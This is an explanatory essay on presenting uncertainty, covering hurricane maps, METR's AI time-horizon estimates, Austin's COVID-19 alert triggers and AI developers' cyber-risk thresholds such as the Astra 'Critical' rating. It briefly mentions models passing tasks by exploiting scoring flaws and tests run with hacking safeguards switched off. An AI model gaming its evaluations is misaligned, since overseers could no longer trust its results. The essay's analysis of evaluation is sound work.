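The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone on its maps to show where the centre of a storm will probably go. It sets the width from its own recent forecast errors, and the cone widens because forecasts are less accurate for later days. *Non-expert interpretations of hurricane forecast uncertainty visualizations* (Ruginski et al., 2016) found that people who saw the cone tended to think the storm itself would grow. Drawing a set of possible paths instead reduced this mistake but caused another. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) found that people expected more damage at a place if one of the lines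 happened to cross it.

When a chart extends an AI trend to 2030 inside a widening band, the band widens only because forecasters know less about 2030 than about next year. Some readers will think it shows AI becoming more powerful or more erratic.

Simple intervals cause confusion too. The psychologists Susan Joslyn and Sonia Savelli studied temperature forecasts that put a bracket around the predicted daytime high to show its likely range. About a third of the people who saw the bracket took its ends for the day's high and the night's low, even with a key beside it. Far fewer made this mistake when the same interval appeared in words. In *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, Joslyn and Savelli (2021) use the term "deterministic construal error" for assuming that a picture shows a definite quantity and not realising it is about uncertainty. They add that many experiments would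 miss the error because they tell participants at the start that the display shows uncertainty.

The most promising alternative is the quantile dotplot, which shows a forecast as a pile of dots that people can count, each standing for an equally likely outcome. If a plot of a bus's arrival has 50 dots and five of them fall before 8:10, the bus has a one in ten chance of coming before then. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes and colleagues (2018) asked people to decide when to catch a bus and rewarded good decisions. People with the 50-dot display earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, five percentage points more than people who saw no uncertainty information. They also did better than people who saw a written probability. However, the participants made many such decisions, while someone who sees an AI chart in the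 news will look at it once.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long its tasks take people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. If several succeed, METR takes the geometric mean of their times (the nth root of the product of n times), so that one very slow person affects the result less than in an ordinary average. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. The professionals start with no background on the task, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer rather than to someone who already knows the project.

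The model then attempts every task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR describes about 230 tasks and typically eight attempts at each, which would mean more than 1,800 attempts for each dot on the chart, but its chart page lists six attempts per task and about 1,000 in all. Staff also check suspicious attempts, in case the model passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

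These totals make the evidence look stronger than it is, because repeated attempts at one task often end the same way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The number of different tasks matters more, but the 230 tasks belong to about 80 families of related tasks.

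METR next fits a curve that links the length of a task to the model's chance of completing it:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the model completes the task, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the model's time horizon. The slope β (beta) sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, so x is 0 and p is one half. This means h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

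A computer finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. This stops the largest families from dominating the result.

METR calculates the interval by bootstrapping, which estimates how the horizon would have changed with a different set of tasks. It draws task families at random from the ones it has, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It fits a new curve to this sample and records the new horizon. METR repeats this many times and publishes the middle 95% of the recorded horizons as the interval.

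The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. A model succeeds with probability p on tasks of length h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), which is h × (1/4)^(1/β) for 80%. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are 11 hours 59 minutes at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.6. This makes the curve very flat, with a predicted chance of success of about 93% on a ten-minute task, 50% at 12 hours and 40% at 24 hours.

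A flat curve makes the horizon hard to estimate precisely. If the true success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 on 12-hour tasks were 45% instead of 50%, with the same slope, its horizon would be about 8.6 hours. At 55%, it would be almost 17 hours. METR would need a great many long tasks to tell 45% from 55%, and it had only a few.

The shape of the curve can also make a model's horizon shorter when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very short tasks that it should have found easy, which flattened the fitted curve. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the curve became steeper and crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length, so the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

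*How to game the METR plot* points out a similar oddity in the first version of the chart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got a horizon of 59 minutes although it completed roughly 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, because it failed every task of two to four hours and those failures lowered the whole curve. The critique objects to drawing large conclusions about the future of AI, or about US-China competition, from as few as 14 samples.

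METR tested how much a few tasks could affect its time-horizon estimates by leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. For most models the 50% horizon changed by 5–10%, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model had done much better than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

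The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by people fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are therefore likely to be there partly because somebody overestimated them. When METR tried to correct for this, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon came out 25–40% lower, though METR warned against relying on that result. The published interval leaves out this source of error.

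### The figure for Claude Opus 4.5, step by step

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes), with an interval from 109 to 1,225 minutes. The top of the interval is about 11 times the bottom. Even on a logarithmic axis, the interval extends further above the estimate than below it, because the top is 4.2 times the estimate and the estimate is 2.7 times the bottom.

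The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spans a factor of 11, or about three and a half doublings. At the long-run pace METR found, one doubling every six to seven months, that is roughly two years of progress. The data cannot show that the model was clearly ahead of one with a horizon of four hours, though a reader who sees only the dot might think it was.

The top of the interval is high because METR had few tasks hard enough for the model to fail. Some of the random redraws leave out most of those tasks, so little remains to pull the curve down. METR did not believe the top figure, and said it would be surprised if more testing showed a horizon above 20 hours. It based that judgment on staff's experience of using the model and on other benchmarks, neither of which the interval reflects. A publisher in this position should state its own judgment next to the interval, since most readers will otherwise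 assume it believes both ends.

### Misreadings that METR has corrected

In January 2026 METR published a list of common misreadings of the chart, written by one of the researchers who created it. The researcher stood by the core results but thought many people overstated their precision, and had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The table gives the main corrections.

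| What people conclude from a five-hour horizon | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| The model can work alone for five hours | Five hours is the person's time. The model usually finishes much faster |
| The model can do any five-hour job | The figure is for software and research tasks. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision, and about two minutes for Claude 4.5 Sonnet making coffee |
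| People can safely hand over any task shorter than five hours | Some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time |
| A model 10% or 20% above the previous record is a real advance | Differences of that size mean very little, although comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than single horizons |
| At ten hours, the model will automate twice as much work | It may need help half as often, but each failure will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix |
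| The 80% horizon is an independent check on the 50% horizon | Both come from one curve with two parameters, so a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon |

Horizons for 99% success would be more useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on a model, but METR doesn't publish them because they are hard to measure. The researcher estimated that it would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, more than METR's entire collection. And if mistakes made even 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could reach 99%, and every model's horizon would come out as zero.

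The estimates also depend on how people are timed. Using an ordinary average of their times would make the estimated task lengths about 25% longer. METR also ignores failed attempts, although a task that a professional gives up on after six hours probably takes longer than that. The researcher considered these choices reasonable and thought consistency mattered most, because a convention that lengthens every task by the same factor does not change the trend.

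### Why the slope is firmer than the dots

The researcher wanted readers to look at the rate of improvement rather than at any single model. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. Errors in individual points also matter less over a long history. If horizons have grown 10,000-fold, they have doubled about 13 times, so getting the latest horizon wrong by a factor of two changes the doubling time by only about 8%.

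An outside analyst's check supports this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Individual horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

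Neither argument covers an error that grows with task length. If METR's strongest professionals tended to take the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the slope would be wrong. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data. METR's researcher had a related worry, which came from a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, so a consistent mistake in those estimates could have distorted the apparent speed-up in progress in 2025.

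Equal distances on the axis may not represent equal increases in difficulty, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) replaced METR's logistic curve with a more flexible one, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about two and 30 minutes of human time, tasks barely got harder for AI as they got longer. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although the chart shows both tenfold increases as the same distance. Part of the trend's apparent speed may come from models moving through the range where longer tasks were barely harder.

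Estimates of the slope also vary with the tasks and the period. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a method inspired by METR's to a different benchmark. It gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 37.7 hours, about three times METR's figure, and estimates a doubling time of 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, November 2026) gave METR's latest doubling time as about 3.6 months.

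These doubling times differ by only a few months, but they lead to very different forecasts. Over two years, horizons would grow eightfold with a doubling time of eight months, 32-fold with 4.8 months and about 100-fold with 3.6 months. Forecasters also disagree about whether the doubling time will keep shrinking. According to METR's researcher, changing a single assumption about this in one well-known forecasting model can move the date at which AI fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050. A chart should therefore make any line beyond the last data point look clearly different from the line through the data, and name the assumption used to extend it.

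### When models outgrow the test

This kind of measurement needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the tasks did little to show the upper limit of its ability. David Rein of METR, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

METR had anticipated the problem. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from about 170 tasks to 228 but acknowledged that relatively few of them were beyond the newest models. A month later, METR (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. In May, it issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

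The November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks long enough to measure current models again. Faisal writes that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. But the human times in the new set are mostly estimates, so METR has reduced the uncertainty caused by a lack of long tasks while adding uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. An interval computed only by resampling the tasks would leave out that added uncertainty.

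METR also added tasks that a computer can't score. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its staff scored, and to rate philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models rated arguments less well than people did. METR still saw progress, describing designs by models a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" and those by Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". METR's Matt Putz said that tasks requiring judgment are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and the set contains only a few of them. METR is right to report these results in words, because a second line on the chart, based on so few tasks, would look as reliable as the first.

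The chart's relevance to ordinary work is more sharply disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the real-world horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam's extrapolated figures were 33 and 41 times higher.

The size of the gap depends on several choices. Naam estimated the METR figures from an index of benchmark scores, so they are not measurements that METR published. Naam also discusses two objections: Anthropic's models may be far ahead of the two companies', and staff may give AI some impossible tasks, which would lower the real-world horizon. Still, the direction of the gap matches OpenAI's report that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. A caption such as "software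 tasks with clear, checkable answers" would prevent much of the confusion if it stays attached when people share the image.

### Drawing the time-horizon chart

Understanding AI noted that when METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.6, readers had to hover over the dot to see the interval. A screenshot in a news story or on social media leaves out the interval if it appears only on hovering, so it should always be visible. The label should also give the range in words, as in "about 5 hours; could be 2 to 20", because people understood the temperature ranges better in words than as brackets.

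Countable dots would suit METR's method because its resampling already produces a long list of possible horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR could draw 40 dots, with one below 1 hour 49 minutes and one above 20 hours 25 minutes. A caption could explain that each dot is a result METR might have got with a different set of tasks. Dots for dozens of models would make the chart unreadable, so they belong on a separate panel for the newest model. METR should test the dots on readers first, because the bus experiment used a quantity that people already understood.

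A grey zone at the top of the chart, labelled "too few tasks to measure here", would show the uncertainty for models near the limit of the test more clearly than a longer error bar. The hurricane research suggests that many people would read a longer bar as a sign that the model is more powerful or less predictable. The grey zone also lets a publisher keep plotting new results without implying that their exact height is reliable.

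## How to present a threshold when nobody is sure it has been crossed

METR's time-horizon chart has no line marked "dangerous", so an error of a few hours does not require anyone to act. Once a publisher ties an action to a value, a similar error can close restaurants or delay the release of an AI model. Uncertainty matters most when a reading is close to the threshold, which is also when people most want to know which side it is on.

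### Thresholds on harm, capability and proxies

A harm threshold is an amount or a chance of damage that somebody has decided not to accept. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one catastrophe in 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. People without technical training can argue about such a limit because it specifies what might be lost and how often. But it is hard to tell whether a new technology has crossed it, because there is little or no accident record.

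Testers can check whether an AI system has crossed a capability threshold before anyone gets hurt. But the public cannot tell from the result how likely harm is, because that also depends on who gets access to the system, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. Murray and colleagues criticise AI developers' frameworks for measuring a source of risk rather than the risk itself.

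A proxy threshold is a value of something observable that tends to move with the danger, such as hospital admissions or a test score. Anyone with the data can see whether the threshold has been crossed. Crossing it indicates danger only if the link between the proxy and the danger holds, and the publisher has to explain that link.

An AI risk level usually relies on a chain of inference. Testers infer a capability from a test score, and readers then infer the harm for themselves. Each step adds uncertainty that the level's name does not show.

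### How Austin set its triggers

Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021), in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, explain a public threshold in unusual detail. From May 2020, Austin, Texas, had an alert system with blue, yellow, orange and red stages, ranging from advice to avoid large gatherings to an order to stay at home. The city moved between stages according to the seven-day average of daily COVID-19 hospital admissions. In the version that Yang and colleagues calculated for October 2020, an average above 10 triggered yellow, above 20 orange and above 120 red. Each stage had to last at least two weeks.

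The triggers were meant to keep COVID-19 patients within the 331 intensive care beds that Austin's hospitals thought they could provide, with as few days of costly restrictions as possible. The researchers used hospital admissions as a proxy for demand for those beds. They rejected confirmed cases because the counts rose and fell with the amount of testing, and deaths because they came weeks late. *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* describes two public dashboards that came out of the work, one showing daily admissions and the other forecasting hospital demand.

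To calculate the triggers, Yang and colleagues built a simulation of the epidemic and fitted it to Austin's hospital data to estimate how much each stage slowed the virus. They ran it 300 times with different random events and inputs. They gave each day in blue a penalty of 1, in yellow 10, in orange 100 and in red 1,000, then searched for the triggers with the lowest total penalty that kept intensive care within capacity in at least 95% of the runs. When they tested those triggers in 300 new runs, intensive care beds ran out in 2.7% of them.

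The same simulation shows how much the choice of proxy matters. One rule, based on France's, turned red when COVID-19 patients filled 60% of intensive care beds. Beds still ran out in 38% of runs, because many of the next patients are already infected by the time intensive care is that full. The median time in red was 39 days, against 14 for Austin's rule. Under a rule from the Harvard Global Health Institute, based on new cases, beds never ran out, but the alert was red for 42 days. The comparison favored Austin's rule, since the researchers had tuned it to the simulation they used.

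The 95% assurance was valid only if the simulation's assumptions were correct. In October 2020 the hospitals cut their estimate of available beds from 331 to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. Yang and colleagues worked out that the orange and red stages should start earlier. The city didn't announce this until admissions were rising, because it feared undermining trust. In the meantime, residents who followed the published triggers were presumably relying on ones the city no longer meant to use.

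A publisher can be unsure where a threshold should be as well as whether a reading has passed it. Austin's alert level went to red on 23 December and stayed there for 48 days, although the original simulations had projected a likely range of 0 to 16. Intensive care demand peaked just below the new limit, so the system achieved its main aim, but the simulations had all assumed a fixed number of beds.

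A proxy can also give a false alarm. *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, which describes an earlier two-stage version of the system, warns that outbreaks in places such as nursing homes could quickly raise admissions and trigger an unnecessary lockdown.

### What developers mean by "Critical"

AI developers describe most of their thresholds in words. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' thresholds for hacking, some of which appear below in shortened form. "Hardened" targets are ones their owners have taken care to defend.

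| Company | Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets |
| OpenAI | Critical | Without human help, build working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
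| Microsoft | Critical | Give a low-skilled person meaningful help in exploiting major flaws, or help well-resourced experts carry out novel attacks on hardened targets |
| Amazon | Critical | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them |

A model could meet Microsoft's or Amazon's definition of Critical well before it met OpenAI's, so a headline that uses "Critical" without naming the company is ambiguous. Meta ties its thresholds to outcomes, such as an automated break-in to a fully patched corporate network. According to Jackson and colleagues, Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had acknowledged the risk of AI-assisted hacking but had set no threshold for it as of January 2026. Anthropic dropped its unfinished hacking threshold in February.

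*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The frameworks used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions, and they often qualified important steps, such as pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider". The scores involve judgment, and a young industry was bound to do badly on these criteria, but outsiders can't check whether a company has kept a commitment that it "may consider" a step.

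### Translating levels into expected harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a minimum threshold that would apply to every company. For each type of cyberattack they multiply the number of attempts per year (N), the probability that an attempt succeeds (P) and the damage from each success (h):

expected harm = N × P × h

Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected harm with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed and each success costs $2 million, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 10%, the expected harm rises to $300 million, so AI has added $200 million. Anterola and colleagues then adjust the result for access. Public access through a developer's service counts as 1, access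 for vetted customers counts as less, and a model that anyone can download and modify can count as more.

One analysis starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Its benchmark is California's SB-53, which counts more than $1 billion of damage as catastrophic. To keep the added harm below that, the developer of a model that can complete a whole simulated attack would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level. This implies that unrestricted public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year.

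Anterola and colleagues say that these dollar figures are illustrative. They chose many of the inputs themselves, including the adjustments for access, and they compare a yearly total with a legal limit for a single incident. They give no figure for biological weapons because they found the evidence too thin to support one. They also acknowledge that nobody has the power to enforce a shared threshold. The dollar figures are best read as a guide to what an auditor would need to measure.

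Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for hacking that doesn't depend on the dollar figures. It uses a proxy, *The Last Ones*, which is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. A model crosses the threshold when its rate of completing the whole attack, with a fixed amount of computing, is distinguishable from zero. To stop one lucky run from deciding the matter, they require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero. But they chose a Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success. For one success in ten runs it is 0.25%, so a single run can still decide the matter. This is defensible, because a model that completes the attack once has shown that it can. A more serious problem is that a model with a 10% success rate would fail all ten runs about 35% of the time.

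Models had already crossed this threshold when the proposal came out in July 2026. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat attacks on hardened networks, which are higher on the scale, as the open question.

### Updating a probability as evidence arrives

Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which have long been used in other kinds of risk management. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, each with probabilities that depend on the variables leading into it. For phishing, the variables might include how convincing the messages are, how many are sent and how well filters catch them. New evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others.

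The updating follows Bayes' rule. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a model can run a phishing campaign unaided. Models that can do so pass a certain test 90% of the time, and models that cannot pass it 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it has the capability becomes:

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.27 / 0.41, or about 66%

A publisher that worked this way could report how close a model seemed to be to a threshold and which test result had changed the estimate. The starting estimate of 30% would still be a judgment, but phishing, unlike extinction, happens constantly, so the publisher could check its estimates against what happened.

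### The "Critical" rating and the Zero Energy test

OpenAI's Astra model shows how a developer's wording changes as evidence comes in. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its safety testing, slowed the model's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

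On 1 September the company went further and announced that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and an operating system, both well defended, and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened systems but gives no number, so readers cannot check how far the evidence went beyond the minimum.

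Outside evidence came on 1 December from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra on all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on none. The institute regards the results as supporting OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical.

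Twelve successes in 12 runs give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 100% for the success rate, so there is little direct uncertainty about the result. The indirect uncertainty is larger. The AI Security Institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the simulation had no security team watching for intruders, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The abstract of the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns about the safeguards in its second sentence, which is good practice, but does not mention the lack of defenders or the setup error.

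Whether the test satisfies OpenAI's definition depends on whether a network with nobody defending it counts as a "hardened target", and people could reasonably disagree about that. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which fits the definition's requirement of novel attacks. The five hours in Constantin's headline is the time the fastest run took, and the median was 15.4 hours.

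A single level also hides mixed evidence. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that in its hardest set of tests the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17% of the first three groups. The improvement is large, but a reader who hears only "Critical" would not guess that the model failed every elite challenge.

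A capability threshold also does not track harm closely. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was seeing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap models that anyone can download, so the rise in harm had little to do with whether the most advanced model was Critical. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC still treated the Zero Energy result as a reason to act.

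### Did anyone ask the public?

In Austin, a task force of scientists, health authorities, hospitals and elected officials designed the alert system. The city then explained it through a dashboard and daily messages, but Yang and colleagues do not describe any consultation with residents beforehand. The goals had broad support, since few people want hospitals to run out of beds or restrictions to last longer than necessary. The numbers used to pursue those goals were more debatable. A 95% assurance leaves a one in 20 chance of running out of beds, and the scale for weighing restrictions counts one red day as ten times as bad as an orange one. A restaurant owner and an intensive care nurse might well have chosen different numbers.

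The public has had even less say over AI thresholds. Governments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul asked for input from companies, civil society, academics and other countries, and Jackson and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that it was still needed. Companies wrote the thresholds in the table above and decide when a model has crossed one. OpenAI released Astra after judging that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but gave no figure for how small the risk had to be.

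California's legislature came closest to a democratic decision when it defined a catastrophic risk in SB-53 as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But the definition covers only the size of a catastrophe, not how probable a catastrophe people should tolerate. Members of the public could help decide that probability without knowing anything about software, for instance by saying how many unnecessary shutdowns they would accept to avoid one disaster.

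### A reading of 9 and a threshold of 10

Suppose an indicator has a threshold of 10 and its latest reading is 9, with a standard error of 2, meaning that readings typically differ from the true value by about 2. The threshold is half a standard error above the reading, since (10 − 9) / 2 = 0.5. If errors follow the usual bell curve and there is no other information, the chance that the true value exceeds 10 is about 31%, the share of the curve beyond that point.

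Other information would change this figure. The 31% would be too high if every earlier reading had been close to 6, and too low if the quantity had been growing quickly since the measurement.

The publisher also needs a rule for raising the level, and any rule will sometimes be wrong. If the true value is 9, a rule that requires only one reading above 10 will raise the level wrongly about 31% of the time. Requiring two independent readings in a row above 10 cuts that to about 10% (0.31 × 0.31). But if the true value is 11, the same requirement cuts the chance of a correct upgrade from 69% to 48%, so the publisher would miss a real crossing slightly more than half the time.

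| Rule for upgrading | False upgrade if the true value is 9 | Correct upgrade if the true value is 11 |
|---|---|---|
| One reading above 10 | 31% | 69% |
| Two readings in a row above 10 | 10% | 48% |
| Average of two readings above 10 | 24% | 76% |
| One reading above 8 | 69% | 93% |

Averaging two readings is better on both counts than using one, because their errors partly cancel out. Austin's seven-day average had a similar benefit. Acting on any reading above 8 catches nearly every real crossing but also raises the level in most cases where it shouldn't.

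These figures assume that the errors are independent. If the test itself is flawed, every repetition will share the flaw. The 12 Zero Energy runs presumably all had the same head start, so another 12 runs would not have shown how much the head start mattered.

### Four ways to publish the same reading

The table below shows how a publisher could report the reading of 9.

| Format | Example | Main weakness |
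|---|---|---|
| Bare level | "Below the threshold" | Hides a 31% chance of being wrong |
| Level with a probability | "Below the threshold, with about a 31% chance that the true value is above it" | Needs a probability that the publisher can defend |
| "Cannot rule out" band | "We cannot rule out a crossing" | Could mean 2% or 60% |
| Rule naming the action | "We restrict access whenever the chance of a crossing is above 20%. It is now 31%, so restrictions start today" | Depends on the publisher following its own rule |

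A risk level given alone is the easiest message to repeat, but like the colours on the Georgia map, it changes abruptly at the boundary, so 9.9 and 10.1 get different levels. Giving a probability avoids that jump. The trust experiments did not test messages about thresholds, but they are evidence against using "cannot rule out" on its own, because it is as vague as the sentence that lowered trust most.

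If a threshold names the action that follows, outsiders can check whether the publisher kept its word, and the publisher has to decide in advance how much uncertainty justifies acting. The terrorism alert colours worked better for institutions that had attached procedures to them.

The formats work best together, with the action always included and the probability included whenever the publisher can defend one. OpenAI probably could not have defended a percentage for Astra in early August. It could still have said something like this:

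> Astra is much better than our earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. We do not yet know whether it meets our Critical threshold. Until we do, we will slow its development and pause internal work that does not meet our stricter security rules. We will publish our decision and the evidence for it within four weeks.

This wording is as honest as "cannot rule out", and it adds what the company is doing and when the uncertainty should end. Readers can follow it without knowing what Critical means.

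### Upgrading as a precaution

A precautionary upgrade raises the level before the evidence shows that a crossing has happened. The argument for it is that missing a real crossing and upgrading falsely do different amounts of harm. If p is the chance of a crossing, upgrading is worthwhile when p times the harm of a miss is greater than (1 − p) times the harm of a false upgrade. At 31%, that is true if a miss is more than about 2.2 times as harmful as a false upgrade. If a miss is 20 times as harmful, the publisher should upgrade at any chance above about 5%.

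OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra as a precaution, 25 days before it concluded that the model was Critical. If it had waited, the model would have spent those 25 days under weaker controls. One success doesn't show that precautionary upgrades are usually right, though.

The objection is that false upgrades also hurt people. OpenAI expects its extra checks on Astra to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defense against hackers, and it gave only a small group of testers early access to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities. If criminals are already using cheap models that anyone can download, holding back defenders makes some attacks more likely to succeed. A false upgrade may therefore cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

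If developers label models Critical as a precaution whenever they can't show otherwise, most new models may soon carry the label and people will stop noticing it, as they did with the yellow terrorism alert. OpenAI avoided part of this problem by distinguishing "cannot rule out" from "meets". Other developers could do the same by labelling a model "treated as Critical" until they have the evidence.

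A precautionary level should also come with conditions for lowering it. Austin lowered its COVID-19 alert level to orange in February 2021 and to yellow in March, when hospital admissions fell below the triggers. An AI developer could state in advance which test results would end a precaution and how long the precaution will last without those results.

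## When a calm reading gives false reassurance

Austin lowered its alert level in 2021 because hospital admissions had fallen below its thresholds. A lower level is good news only if the reading would have stayed high if the danger remained, and often it would not have. Even an accurate reading can leave people thinking they are safer than they are. It may be out of date, be missing data, or measure something other than what worries them, or nobody may have looked hard enough to find the harm.

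### Late and missing data

Pandemic figures were always out of date. Bunk's *Covid-19 Dashboards Are Vital, Yet Flawed, Sources of Public Information* puts the delay in digital dashboards at up to ten days. If infections double every week, a ten-day delay means the true figure is about 2.7 times the one on the screen, so someone relying on the dashboard would be too relaxed. Once infections start falling, the same delay makes things look worse than they are, and that person would be too cautious.

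Gaps in the data can also look like good news. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) based its 2022 county risk levels partly on hospital reports. According to CDC's *Indicators for Monitoring COVID-19 Community Levels and Making Public Health Recommendations* (2022), if hospitals in an area reported nothing for a week, the agency published "N/A", so readers could see the gap. But if hospitals gave bed figures on only three days out of seven, CDC averaged those three and published the result like any other. This probably mattered little, because about 95% of hospitals reported on any given day. Counts of AI incidents rely on the press and have no such coverage, so a month with few recorded incidents may only mean that journalists were covering other stories.

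One of CDC's measures was the share of staffed hospital beds that COVID-19 patients occupied. The total included overflow beds, so the measure could improve because conditions were getting worse. A region with 100 COVID-19 patients in 900 beds would be at 11%, above the 10% threshold for the middle risk level. If its hospitals then opened 150 emergency beds in corridors, the share would drop to 9.5%, below the threshold, with the same number of patients. CDC acknowledged that counting such beds could make hospitals seem to have more room than they did.

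### The US map of February 2022

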